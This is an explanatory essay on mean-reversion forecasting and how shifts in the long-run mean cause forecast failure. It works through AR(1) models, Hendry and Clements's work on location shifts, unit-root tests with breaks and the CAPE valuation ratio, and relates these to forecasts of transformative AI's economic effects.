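# When forecasts of a return to the mean fail because the mean has moved, and what this implies for forecasting transformative AI

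## Mean reversion as a starting point for forecasts

Mean reversion is the tendency of a series, such as a price, an interest rate or a growth rate, to move back towards its long-run average, or mean, after departing from it. Forecasters often rely on it. When oil costs twice its usual price, or shares trade at an unusually high multiple of company profits, they usually predict a drift back towards the old level, and this is often a good guess. It fails badly when the mean itself has moved. Forecasts of artificial intelligence raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, since much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects is about whether growth over the past century or two is a reliable guide to the next few decades.

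### Base rates and the outside view

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a textbook project he started in Israel in the 1970s. After about a year of weekly meetings, when the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, he asked each member to write down how long the full draft would take. All the guesses fell between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. Fox thought that about 40 percent had never finished, and could not recall one that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Fox also rated Kahneman's team a little below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

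The teams that Fox remembered are a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to forecast from. The 40 percent is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within the class. Forecasting from the class instead of the details of the case is called the outside view. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the team's own method, extrapolating from the chapters already written, the inside view. Kahneman attributes the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome to luck. He claims only that a properly chosen class gives a roughly correct forecast, which the forecaster can then adjust for whatever is special about the case.

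A prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster holds before weighing the evidence specific to the case. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished this early belief from a base rate, which is a kind of data. A forecaster with no record to consult still has a prior, which may come from theory or a hunch. Taking the outside view amounts to building the prior from a base rate where one exists.

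Choosing the reference class takes judgment. To predict a novel's sales, a publisher could compare it with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The broadest class provides plenty of data but may include books too different to compare. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new book's sales could easily fall outside their range. The choice is harder for AI, and forecasters disagree about it.

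Kahneman and Tversky also gave a recipe for combining the class with the case. Suppose the publisher's instinct says 12,000 copies, and books of that type sell 4,000 on average. Suppose also that the publisher, shown two manuscripts, expects to pick the better seller 80 percent of the time. The recipe converts that 80 percent into a rough correlation between predictions and outcomes, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and shrinks the gap between instinct and average by that factor:

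4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

A publisher with no predictive skill should guess 4,000 for every manuscript, and one with perfect skill can keep the estimate of 12,000. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that their method will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional, which in most situations is not worthwhile. This argument is strong for novels but weaker where missing a single exceptional case would do more damage than a long run of false alarms.

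### Selection effects and real pulls

The correction towards 4,000 in the publisher's example reflects the publisher's limited knowledge, and nothing pulls the book's sales to that level. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it appears whenever someone selects extreme cases from data that contain some luck. Last year's most profitable firms will on average do a little worse this year, because some of them were lucky and luck does not carry over. Mean reversion, by contrast, is a property of a process over time, in which something about how the series is generated keeps bringing it back to the same level.

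Economists have long confused regression to the mean with real convergence. Milton Friedman's *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (1992) revisits a 1933 book by Horace Secrist, who grouped businesses by their values in the first year of the data and found that the group averages moved closer together over time. Secrist concluded that firms were converging in size. Harold Hotelling pointed out in a review that the averages would have moved apart if Secrist had grouped the same firms by their values in the last year, so the grouping had produced the pattern. Hotelling wrote that real convergence would appear as a steady fall in the variance among individual firms.

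Friedman found the same slip in a 1991 review of a respected book on productivity. The review relied on a chart of 16 industrial countries in which those with the lowest productivity in 1950 had grown fastest by 1979. When Friedman redrew the chart with 1979 productivity in place of 1950 productivity, the relationship all but disappeared outside Japan and the United States. The countries probably had converged, since the spread among them did shrink, but the original chart was poor evidence for it. A forecaster who relies on mean reversion therefore needs a series that keeps returning to one level, and preferably a reason why it should, not just a chart in which extremes fade.

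### The standard model

The simplest model of such a series is

next value = m + f × (current value − m) + noise

Here m is the long-run mean, and f, a number between 0 and 1, is the persistence, or the fraction of today's gap from the mean that remains in the next period. The noise is a random shock that averages zero. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1). Without the noise, it has the same form as the correction for book sales, with persistence in place of predictive skill.

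To look further ahead, the forecaster applies the rule repeatedly. Next year's expected gap is f times today's, the gap in the year after is f times that, and future shocks drop out because they average zero. The forecast h years ahead is

m + f^h × (current value − m)

As h grows, f^h shrinks towards zero and the forecast approaches m. The half-life is the time the expected gap takes to halve. Solving f^h = 1/2 for h gives a half-life of ln 0.5 / ln f. This is one year when f = 0.5, about 6.6 years when f = 0.9 (an example also used in the university lecture notes *Financial Time Series*), and 34 years when f = 0.98.

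When f = 1, the series no longer reverts to the mean. It becomes a random walk, in which every shock is permanent and the best forecast is that the next value will equal the latest one (the no-change forecast). The table compares mean reversion with a random walk for an invented commodity that costs $90 today. Its long-run mean is $50, and its yearly shocks have a standard deviation of $5.

| Years ahead | Forecast, f = 0.9 | Standard error | Forecast, f = 1 | Standard error |
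|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $86.0 | $5.0 | $90 | $5.0 |
| 5 | $73.6 | $9.3 | $90 | $11.2 |
| 10 | $63.9 | $10.8 | $90 | $15.8 |
| 20 | $54.9 | $11.4 | $90 | $22.4 |

Next year's forecasts are $4 apart, less than a typical shock. After 20 years they are $35 apart, entirely because they use different values of f. A forecaster who assumes mean reversion will also be more confident. The course notebook *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model* derives the variance of the forecast error h years ahead for an AR(1) series. It is the variance of one shock multiplied by (1 − f^(2h)) / (1 − f²), which levels off as h grows. In the example, the standard error of the mean-reverting forecast never exceeds $11.50, while that of the random walk grows without limit.

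Those errors are too small if the forecaster has m or f wrong. The notebook recommends at least 50 observations for estimating the model, and preferably 200, which would take two centuries to collect at one a year. With only a few decades of data, an f of 0.9 can look much like an f of 0.98, although the half-lives are 6.6 and 34 years.

The forecast also depends on which quantity the forecaster expects to revert. *Financial Time Series* models the growth of US output from 1947 to 1991, using three past quarters instead of one. Growth averaged 0.77 percent a quarter. Starting from early 1991, the model forecasts growth of 0.12 percent for the next quarter, then 0.46, then 0.75, and about 0.8 after that, so forecast growth is back near its average within a year. For the level of GDP, a standard test could not rule out that shocks are permanent, so growth may return to its average without the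 economy ever recovering the output it lost.

### Why a return is a reasonable default

Prices of goods tend to revert to a mean because producers and buyers respond to them. When a price rises well above the cost of production, producers expand, newcomers enter and buyers economise, and the price comes down. When it falls below cost, producers cut back until it recovers. The long-run mean is therefore roughly the cost of production, and it shifts when that cost changes.

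Traders appear to believe in the mechanism. *Mean Reversion in Equilibrium Asset Prices* (Bessembinder, Coughenour and colleagues, 1995) compared the prices of futures contracts, which fix a price today for later delivery, across delivery dates. For crude oil, the prices implied that traders expected 44 percent of a typical shock to reverse within eight months. If the reversal follows the standard model, the half-life is a little under ten months. The expected reversal was also large for farm products, smaller for metals, and barely detectable for financial assets. This evidence concerns what traders expected, not whether prices later reverted.

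A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, and an investor who pays more for the same profits earns less on each dollar. A high price relative to profits therefore implies low future returns, unless profits grow faster than they used to. The ratio of price to profits won't necessarily fall, though, because low returns can come either from a drop in the price, which restores the old ratio, or from many years of low income on shares that stay expensive.

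The statistical evidence for mean reversion in share prices is weaker than the argument for it. Poterba and Summers (1988) examined the United States and 17 other countries in *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices*. In the working-paper version, they estimated that temporary swings accounted for more than half of the variance in monthly returns. They considered two explanations, changes in the return that investors demand and price fads that fade over several years, and doubted that changes in risk could account for swings of that size. They also warned that the available tests have little power to detect long departures from fundamental value. A 1991 reappraisal with almost the same title, *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices?*, split the American data by period. It found reversion from 1926 to 1946, but after 1946 above-average returns tended to persist.

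National growth rates are a better example of mean reversion. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, measured how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next, using data on up to 142 countries. Countries that grew one percentage point faster than average in one decade grew, on average, about 0.3 points faster than average in the next. Past growth explained between 6 and 13 percent of the variation in the following decade. Growth per person has historically averaged 2 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 2 percent, so the forecast for a country growing at 8 percent would be roughly 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8 percent a year over the next decade.

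Pritchett and Summers used this argument against forecasts that had China and India growing at close to their recent pace for decades. They recalled Paul Samuelson's 1961 textbook, which gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, and the belief in the late 1980s that Japan would go on outgrowing everyone else. Forecasters made the opposite mistake about Africa, where they were gloomy shortly before many economies began to grow fast. But the study also found that growth in developing countries often changed in sudden large jumps between what the two economists call growth regimes, which complicates forecasts of a return to the mean.

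### Regimes and transformative AI

A regime is a period in which the process producing the data keeps the same long-run mean, trend and variability. The standard model describes a single regime, since m, f and the size of the shocks all stay fixed. A regime shift is a lasting change in the process, unlike a temporary shock. It is called a location shift when the long-run mean changes. Kahneman and Tversky observed that experts readily assume no such change will come. An expert forecasting a firm's revenue assumes normal conditions, and will say that "all bets are off" if there is a war or depression. The expert's range of outcomes is too narrow because it leaves out the chance of abnormal conditions.

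Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Readers tended to underestimate the scale it meant, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. Economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) use the same comparison and add that the transition would take much less time.

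Transformative AI is loosely defined. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would involve. Some definitions of advanced AI use a number instead, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites one that requires world output to grow by 10 percent a year. Either way, transformative AI would be a regime shift by definition, so a forecaster who expects growth to stay near its historical average has assumed that it will not arrive within the forecast period. But abandoning the average whenever growth looks exceptional will repeat the mistakes forecasters made about the Soviet Union and Japan. It is difficult to decide which past average to use as the anchor, and how much weight to give it when there is a real chance that the mean is moving.

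## How a shift in the mean defeats the forecast

Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, examined nine possible sources of forecast error and concluded that the most harmful is a change in the constants of a model, such as its long-run mean. They found that most of the nine do limited damage, although people tend to blame a poor model, bad data or careless estimation when an economic forecast goes badly wrong. They developed this account in the 1990s and later extended it with Jennifer Castle. They call it forecast failure when forecasts are much less accurate than the model's past record would suggest.

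### Why a wrong model can still forecast well

In forecasting competitions, simple extrapolation often beat large economic models, and averages of several forecasts often did well. Older forecasting theory did not predict these results. It assumed that the model represented the economy well and that the economy's structure would stay much the same, in which case the model that fitted the past best would usually forecast best, and averaging it with worse models would not help. Hendry and Clements therefore started from the weaker assumptions that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies both evolve and suddenly shift.

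A wrong model does little harm while the economy is stable. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, prove this for a model that leaves out some of the variables that matter. Suppose inflation depends on wages and oil prices, but a forecaster's model ignores oil. Inflation will be higher than forecast when oil prices rise faster than usual, and lower when they rise more slowly. These errors cancel out over time, so the forecasts are right on average. They are less accurate than a fuller model's would be, but about as accurate as the forecaster expected from the model's fit to past data. The argument requires the omitted variable to keep its old average. If oil prices start to rise permanently faster, the forecasts will be too low year after year.

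### When the mean moves

Castle and colleagues show that forecasts can fail even when a researcher knows the exact equation that generated the data. If the average level of the variable changes and she keeps the old constant, her forecasts miss on average by the full amount of the change until she revises the constant. If the variable only starts to respond more or less strongly to temporary swings in other factors, her errors vary more but still average zero.

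Many of the models that economists use for whole economies also contain a pull towards a long-run level, and economists call them equilibrium-correction models. The standard model of mean reversion is the simplest example. Suppose its mean has moved from m to n, while the forecaster still uses m. The value h years ahead will be

n + f^h × (current value − n) + shocks

The forecast has the same form, with m in place of n and no shocks. Subtract it, and the current value cancels out, which leaves an average error of

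(1 − f^h) × (n − m)

The forecast's error one year ahead is only a fraction 1 − f of the shift in the mean, but it approaches the whole shift as the horizon h grows.

These errors keep the same sign and size, on average, for as long as the forecaster keeps the old mean. Each new forecast starts from the correct latest figure but moves toward the old mean. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) shows that the average error one period after the shift is the same as in the period of the shift. After an upward shift, the model forecasts a fall, as if the higher level were temporary.

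The mean can move even if the constant stays the same. The standard model can be written as next value = c + f × current value + noise, which has a long-run mean of c / (1 − f). With c = 2 and f = 0.8, the mean is 10. If f rises to about 0.867, the mean rises to 15. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call this an induced shift and sort the model's errors by whether they average zero. The table simplifies their list and adds faulty data, another of the nine sources of error.

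| What goes wrong | Do the errors still average zero? | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The mean moves | No | Repeated misses in one direction |
| The estimate of the old mean is wrong | No | Repeated misses in one direction |
| The latest figure is wrong | Only if mistakes in the data do | Looks like a shift until the figure is revised |
| Persistence changes but the mean does not | Yes | Wider spread of errors |
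| The estimate of persistence is imprecise | Yes | Wider spread of errors |
| Future shocks | Yes | Unavoidable spread |

### A worked example

In this example, a series with persistence f = 0.8 originally fluctuated around a mean of 10. The series has a standard deviation of 2, and its yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 1.2. Some time ago the mean moved to 15, and the series has settled there. The forecaster hasn't noticed and still expects a return to 10. Starting from a typical current value of 15, the forecasts are as follows.

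| Years ahead | Reversion forecast | Average outcome | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.00 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 13.20 | 15 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 12.56 | 15 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 12.05 | 15 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 11.64 | 15 | 3.36 |

The next year the forecaster will probably start from a value near 15 again and draw much the same falling curve.

The methods can be compared by their mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, which equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors. For the five-year reversion forecast, the bias contributes 3.36² = 11.3 and future shocks contribute 3.6, for a total of 14.9. The no-change forecast has no bias once the series has settled at its new level. Its mean squared error is 2 × 2² × (1 − 0.8⁵) = 5.4, with or without a shift. If the mean is still 10, the reversion forecast does better, with a mean squared error of 3.6.

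If a forecaster thinks the mean has moved to 15 with probability p and is otherwise still 10, the reversion forecast has an expected squared error of 14.9p + 3.6(1 − p). This exceeds 5.4 once p is above about 16 percent. So a forecaster who thinks the old mean is five times as likely as the new one should still not forecast a full return to 10, because missing a shift adds much more error than wrongly suspecting one.

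The threshold is the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the size of the shift, here (2/5)², or 16 percent. Persistence and the forecast horizon cancel out of the calculation. For a shift of 10 the threshold falls to 4 percent, and for a shift of 3 it rises to 44 percent. If the possible shift is no larger than the standard deviation, the reversion forecast is never worse. The rule assumes that the shift changes only the mean and that the forecaster knows roughly how large it would be.

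Which forecast does better also depends on when the mean moves. The 16 percent is the chance that the mean has already moved. If it moves just after the forecaster publishes, the no-change forecast starts from about 10 and also misses by 3.36 on average. Its mean squared error is then 16.7, slightly worse than the 14.9 of the reversion forecast.

### How a break can hide mean reversion

A forecaster who ignores a past shift can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the series never reverts. Economists test for this by checking whether they can reject f = 1, the random walk, which they call a unit root. In 1982 Nelson and Plosser tested 14 American economic series and could not reject a unit root in 13 of them, according to the handbook chapter *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*. The result suggested that most shocks to the economy are permanent.

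Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, challenged this reading. He showed that when a series reverts to a sloping trend line and that line breaks once, the standard tests cannot reject a unit root, even with unlimited data. He then built tests that allow for a break and applied them to the same 14 series, with a sudden drop in level at the crash of 1929. He rejected a unit root in 11 of them. He also rejected one in quarterly postwar American output once he allowed its trend to flatten at the oil shock of 1973. On this account, ordinary booms and slumps fade, and only those two events had lasting effects.

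Hillebrand (2004), in *Neglecting Parameter Changes in Autoregressive Models*, gives a geometric explanation based on plotting each value of the series against the value before it. In the worked example, the points form one cloud around (10, 10) and another around (15, 15). The slope inside each cloud is 0.8, but the line that best fits all the points is steeper, because it is pulled towards the line through the two centres, which has a slope of 1. If the data cover both regimes equally, the estimated persistence, which is the slope of the fitted line, is about 0.92, and the apparent half-life rises from 3.1 years to 8.5. The effect grows with the distance between the clouds. Hillebrand simulated 9,000 observations from three regimes whose means lay more than six standard deviations apart. Persistence within each regime was about 0.30, but the estimate from the whole sample was 0.98.

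Perron acknowledged that his conclusion depends on treating 1929 and 1973 as events that the ordinary process did not generate. In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews objected that an economist who picks the break date after looking at the data will tend to pick the largest fall, and a test that takes the date as given then overstates the case for a break. An economist can also explain away any large shock by calling it a break, so the method needs some independent reason to think that the process changed.

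The distorted estimate is useful for forecasting. A model fitted to both regimes of the worked example puts the mean at 12.5 and persistence at 0.92, so its five-year forecasts after the shift are only about 0.8 too low, compared with 3.36 before. In 2024 Castle and colleagues found something similar in monthly British GDP. A standard model fitted to 2019 and 2020, when lockdowns caused the largest fall on record, described those two years very badly. But it forecast the next 18 months well, and far better than a version with extra terms that traced the collapse closely. Their models of British wages, fitted to data from 1862 to 2009, also forecast the following nine years worse when they included past shifts. For unemployment, however, allowing for a change in its persistence in 1974 cut the typical forecast error from 0.67 to 0.40 percentage points.

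### Remedies and what they cost

An intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the last forecast was 1 too low, the forecaster raises the next one by 1. Practitioners have done this for decades, and critics have called it a "con factor" and a "cheat term". Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, explained that the correction has no justification if the model is right, but offsets the bias if the mean has moved and the model still uses the old one.

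The latest error also contains the latest random shock, and the correction carries that shock into the forecast. In the worked example, this doubles the variance of the one-year error from 1.44 to 2.88. Removing the bias lowers the mean squared error by only 1.0 at that horizon, so the correction makes the forecast worse on average even though the mean has moved. The added noise is much larger at five years, because the correction adds the same shock to every year of the forecast. Averaging the last four errors removes most of this noise, but the average reflects the full shift only if the shift is at least four years old.

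Differencing means forecasting the change in a series instead of its level. A shift in the mean then appears as a single blip in the year it happens, and the long-run mean drops out of the calculation. For the standard model the differenced forecast is

next value = current value + f × latest change

This is algebraically identical to an intercept correction that uses the latest error. The no-change forecast is cruder and drops the latest change as well. Clements and Hendry explain that such crude rules often do better because the latest observation already reflects every shift and every omitted variable, without the forecaster having to know what they were. But it also includes last period's shock, and they concede that such a rule "closely tracks outcomes after the event" more than it forecasts.

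Pooling means averaging several forecasts. The table adds an equally weighted average of the reversion and no-change forecasts to the worked example and compares mean squared errors five years ahead.

| Forecast | Mean still 10 | Mean moved to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion to 10 | 3.6 | 14.9 |
| No change | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Intercept correction, latest error | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Intercept correction, last four errors | 7.6 | 7.6 |
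| Half reversion, half no change | 4.0 | 6.8 |

The mix does well in both columns. At a 16 percent chance of a shift, its expected squared error is 4.5, while the reversion and no-change forecasts tie at 5.4. The mix works here because the errors of the two forecasts differ. Hendry and Clements warn that after a location shift most forecasts miss in the same direction, so averaging them leaves the bias in place.

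The trade-off between bias and noise also appears in real data. In their 2016 overview, Castle and colleagues forecast year-on-year British GDP growth one quarter ahead through the recession, from early 2008 to mid-2011. A model that used only past growth was too optimistic by 1.1 percentage points on average, with a typical (root mean squared) error of 1.6 points. An intercept correction cut the bias to 0.1 and the typical error to 1.0. The no-change forecast removed the bias almost as well, but it was so noisy that its typical error stayed at 1.6. A model that added inflation and interest rates had a typical error of 2.0, and differencing that model while keeping its estimates cut this to 1.1. An average of all twelve forecasts had a typical error of 1.2 and was still 0.4 points too high on average. The correction helped because growth fell by far more than its usual quarterly noise, whereas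 the shift in the worked example is modest relative to the shocks.

By contrast, the largest fall in output since the war raised British unemployment only from 5.5 to 8 percent, and the long-run relationship between unemployment, interest rates and growth held up. Over 2009 to 2014, intercept corrections raised the typical error of one model from 0.9 to 1.1 points and of another from 1.1 to 1.4. In two earlier periods when unemployment did shift, 1944 to 1949 and 1975 to 1980, the adaptive methods forecast better. Castle and colleagues compare these methods to insurance because they add variance to the forecast whether or not a shift comes.

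A forecaster could correct a forecast only when a test suggests that something has changed. Hendry and Clements tried this on American output growth and on the gap between one-year and three-month interest rates, with 118 rounds of forecasts starting in 1969. For the interest-rate gap, testing first was slightly better than always correcting. The form of the correction mattered more. Carrying recent errors forward through the whole forecast did much worse than never correcting. It was better to leave the last few quarters out when estimating the model's equations, because most of the disturbances before 1982 were brief outliers and few lasting shifts followed. A correction designed for a lasting shift makes forecasts worse when the disturbance is temporary, and the two are hard to tell apart at the time.

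The advantage of adaptive methods also shrinks as forecasts look further ahead. In a comparison that Hendry and Clements cite, poorly fitting extrapolations beat the Norwegian central bank's model up to four quarters ahead, but the bank's model did better at twelve quarters, when the noise in the extrapolations outweighed their smaller bias. A longer forecast also leaves more time for the mean to shift again, which correcting for past errors cannot anticipate.

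Forecasting the shift itself requires much more. Castle and colleagues say that the shift has to be predictable, the relevant information has to exist and reach the forecaster in time, and the model has to use that information already. The information may lie outside ordinary economic data, in new laws or the approach of a war. Volcanoes vent hotter steam before they erupt, and recessions recur often enough for economists to look for similar warning signs. But many other shifts happen only once, so forecasters have no earlier cases from which to learn the signs. Hendry and Clements give the example of Britain's Building Societies Act of 1986.

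## Equity valuations: a ratio that stopped returning to its old average

Investors judge how expensive shares are by comparing their prices with company profits. The best-known measure is CAPE, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, which divides the price of an index of large American companies by its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. Averaging over ten years smooths out recessions, when profits collapse and a ratio based on a single year would make shares look expensive just after their prices had fallen.

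For most of the twentieth century, CAPE rose and fell around a stable level. CFA Institute's *CAPE Is High* (2024) puts its average at 14.1 from 1900 to 1989 and at 26.6 since then, and since 1990 it has almost never been as low as 14.1. Forecasters who expected it to return to its old average have therefore usually been wrong over the past three decades, although they were right at least once.

### How CAPE becomes a forecast

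A shareholder's yearly return after inflation has roughly three parts:

real return ≈ dividend yield + growth in real earnings per share + yearly change in CAPE

*CAPE Fear*, by Rob Arnott and colleagues at the investment firm Research Affiliates, made this calculation in Advisor Perspectives in January 2018. The dividend yield was then 2.0 percent, and real earnings per share had grown by 1.5 percent a year since 1871. At those rates, shares would return 3.5 percent a year after inflation over the next decade if CAPE ended the decade where it began.

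The last term depends on where the forecaster thinks CAPE is going. If CAPE moves from a to b over ten years, the yearly change is (b/a)^(1/10) − 1. The table starts from a CAPE of 30 and keeps the 3.5 percent for dividends and growth.

| CAPE after ten years | Yearly change in CAPE | Real return per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 3.5% |
| 27 | −1.0% | 2.5% |
| 23 | −2.6% | 0.9% |
| 17 | −5.5% | −2.0% |

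Over the decade, an investor gains about 28 percent in purchasing power if the ratio settles at 27 and loses about 18 percent if it returns to 17. Dividends and growth are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the assumed long-run mean.

Many forecasters skip the sum and fit a line to the historical record. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, describes the standard version. As Siegel (2016), in *The Shiller CAPE Ratio*, reports it, the fitted line for data since 1881 is

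real return per year over the next ten years = 0.270 − 0.177 × log₁₀(CAPE)

The fitted line gives returns of 5.7 percent at a CAPE of 16, 0.9 percent at 30 and −1.9 percent at 43. It explains about a third of the variation in ten-year returns, which is a lot for a forecast of share prices. However, ten-year returns from neighbouring starting dates overlap almost completely, so the record holds only about 13 separate decades. Over a single year, the relationship is so loose that Arnott and his colleagues thought it hard to see in a chart without the fitted line.

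A high ratio of prices to earnings can return to its average because prices fall or because earnings catch up. John Campbell and Robert Shiller, the economists who developed CAPE, made the case for expecting prices to fall. In *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*, Campbell and Shiller (2001) used American data from 1871 to 2000 and data for twelve countries since 1970. They found that valuation ratios were poor at forecasting growth in dividends, earnings or productivity and were useful mainly for forecasting changes in share prices, which meant that prices had done most of the adjusting in the past.

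### The warnings of 1996 and 2000

In July 1996 Shiller forecast that the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, would lose 38 percent over the next ten years. He and Campbell presented a version of this research to the Federal Reserve's governors on 3 December. Two days later the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, gave his famous "irrational exuberance" speech. Siegel mentions reports that the speech drew partly on their work.

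The index rose by 41 percent over the ten years instead. Including dividends, shares returned 5.6 percent a year after inflation, against a long-run average of 6.7 percent. Anyone who had ignored CAPE and predicted the average would have been about one point a year too high, while Shiller's forecast for prices was about eight points a year too low. Siegel counts the crash of 2007 to 2009, when the index fell by more than 60 percent, as a partial vindication of Shiller, but it's a weak one because the crash began after the forecast period had ended and from a much higher level.

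Campbell and Shiller's second warning did much better. They repeated it as shares climbed to their peak in 2000, when CAPE reached 43. Carlson, Pelz and Wohar (2001) report in *Will the Valuation Ratios Revert to Their Historical Means?* that, on Campbell and Shiller's estimates, the record-low dividend yields of the time implied a 55 percent fall in real share prices over ten years. Shareholders did poorly over the following decade.

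The poor returns of the decade after 2000 are weaker evidence for the old average than they seem, because a forecaster who believed in the higher average would also have predicted them. A fall in CAPE from 43 to 17, the old average, over ten years lowers returns by 8.9 percent a year. A fall from 43 to 26.6, the average since 1990, lowers them by 4.7 percent a year, which is enough on its own to make a decade's returns poor. The two beliefs gave different forecasts in 1996, when CAPE was already in the mid-twenties. The old average implied a large fall and the new one implied almost none, and the forecast from the new average was much closer to what happened.

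### The forecast of January 2015

In January 2015 CAPE stood at 25.04, 55 percent above its average since 1881, and the fitted line predicted a real return of 2.2 percent a year for the next decade. Siegel calculated that shares would return 5.2 percent a year if CAPE stayed at 25 and earnings and dividends grew at their historical rates. The forecast was 3 points lower because it included an expected fall in CAPE. A fall of 3 percent a year for ten years would bring CAPE down to about 18.5, so the forecast implied that most of the gap between CAPE and its average would close.

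CAPE rose instead, to 34 by April 2024, which added more than 3 percent a year to returns. Over the ten years to the end of 2024, the S&P 500 returned about 13 percent a year with dividends, or nearly 10 percent after inflation. The forecast was too low by more than seven points a year, about six of which came from CAPE rising rather than falling as forecast. For comparison, Arnott and his colleagues cite research in which ten-year returns often differed by as much as four points from those CAPE implied.

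Siegel had argued at the time that 2.2 percent was too low, because changes in accounting rules had depressed the earnings that go into CAPE. He replaced company accounts with profits from the national accounts, whose definition has stayed the same. That raised the forecast to 4.4 percent, or to 5.25 percent in a version that treats dividends as reinvested. The correction removed less than half of the error.

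### Tests for a new average

The dividend yield had given an earlier false alarm. In 1958 it fell below the yield on bonds for the first time, and *Business Week* warned of "an evil omen", because share prices had usually fallen after the two came close. No lasting correction came, and the dividend yield was still below bond yields when Carlson and colleagues wrote in 2001. Following Siegel, they explain that firms had begun to keep more of their profits, which lowered dividends but made them grow faster. The old comparison with bonds therefore no longer meant the same thing.

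Campbell and Shiller acknowledged that ratios so far outside their historical range challenged their view, but they held that there was "no purely statistical method" to settle whether a new era had begun. Carlson and colleagues, working with the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, nonetheless applied a statistical test that searches a series for one or more shifts in its mean. The economist doesn't have to choose the dates of the shifts in advance, so the test avoids the objection Zivot and Andrews made to Perron's method.

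In annual data starting in 1872, the average dividend yield shifted down twice, from 5.2 to 3.6 percent in 1955 and then to 2.7 percent in 1982. In quarterly data starting in 1945, it shifted down once, from 4.0 to 1.9 percent in 1992.

The results for the ratio of prices to the past year's earnings were less clear. Carlson and colleagues found a shift around 1990 in quarterly data, with the average rising from 12.8 to 22.7, but the 95 percent range for its date ran from 1989 to 2000. They found no shift in annual data, where they had set the test to ignore any regime shorter than 19 years. The high valuations of the 1990s had lasted about ten years, and a test with that setting couldn't have found a shift in 1990 until about 2009.

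They argued that neither side could prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, but that the balance of evidence, the standard in a civil trial, favoured a new average price-earnings ratio of 20 to 25, "perhaps even higher". They expected real returns of 4 to 6 percent a year over the next two decades, compared with 7 percent in the past. This forecast was more cautious than the optimists' and far less pessimistic than Campbell and Shiller's, and the average they proposed has held up well.

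CFA Institute published a similar test on CAPE itself in 2024. The test allowed for a single break between 1980 and 1999 and placed it in August 1991. Before then, a rise in CAPE over five years tended to precede a partial fall over the next five, with a coefficient of −0.19. Afterwards the coefficient was −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. This may mean that CAPE no longer reverts, but the period since 1991 contains only six or seven separate five-year spans, too few to measure a slow return to any level.

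### What a forecaster could have known at the time

*Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence* (Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2006), the most thorough study of the shift, also tests whether knowing about it would have helped anyone. Some economists had found that a high dividend-price ratio, the dividend yield on an index of American shares, forecast high returns in the following year, while others had found no such relationship. When Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh estimated this relationship over successive 30-year windows, the coefficient ranged from about 0.5 down to zero.

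The coefficient measures how much next year's return rises with the ratio. For the whole period from 1927 to 2004 it was 0.094, which means that a dividend yield 10 percent above its average (4.4 percent instead of 4 percent, for example) raises the expected return by about 0.9 percentage points. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh then split the data at 1991. The coefficient was 0.235 both before and after the split, two and a half times its value for the whole period.

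A chart of each year's return against the dividend yield at the start of the year explains this. The points from before 1991 form a band that slopes upwards. The later points form a second band with the same slope, but further to the left, because yields had fallen by more than half while average returns stayed about the same. A single line fitted through both bands is much flatter than either, because it has to cross the gap between them. The gap also makes the ratio look more persistent than it is, for the reason Hillebrand gave.

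They corrected for this by measuring the ratio relative to the average of its own regime. Statistical tests strongly rejected a constant average but did not clearly distinguish between one shift, in 1991, and two, around 1954 and 1994. The table gives the results for each case. The half-lives are calculated from the persistence, as in the standard model.

| Shifts allowed for | Coefficient on next year's return | Share of variation explained | Persistence of the ratio | Half-life |
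|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | under 5% | 0.91 | 7.3 years |
| One (1991) | 0.235 | 10% | 0.77 | 2.7 years |
| Two (1954 and 1994) | 0.455 | 22% | 0.61 | 1.4 years |

The coefficient is almost five times as large with two shifts in the average as with none. On this reading, the ratio kept returning quickly to an average, but that average was different in each period.

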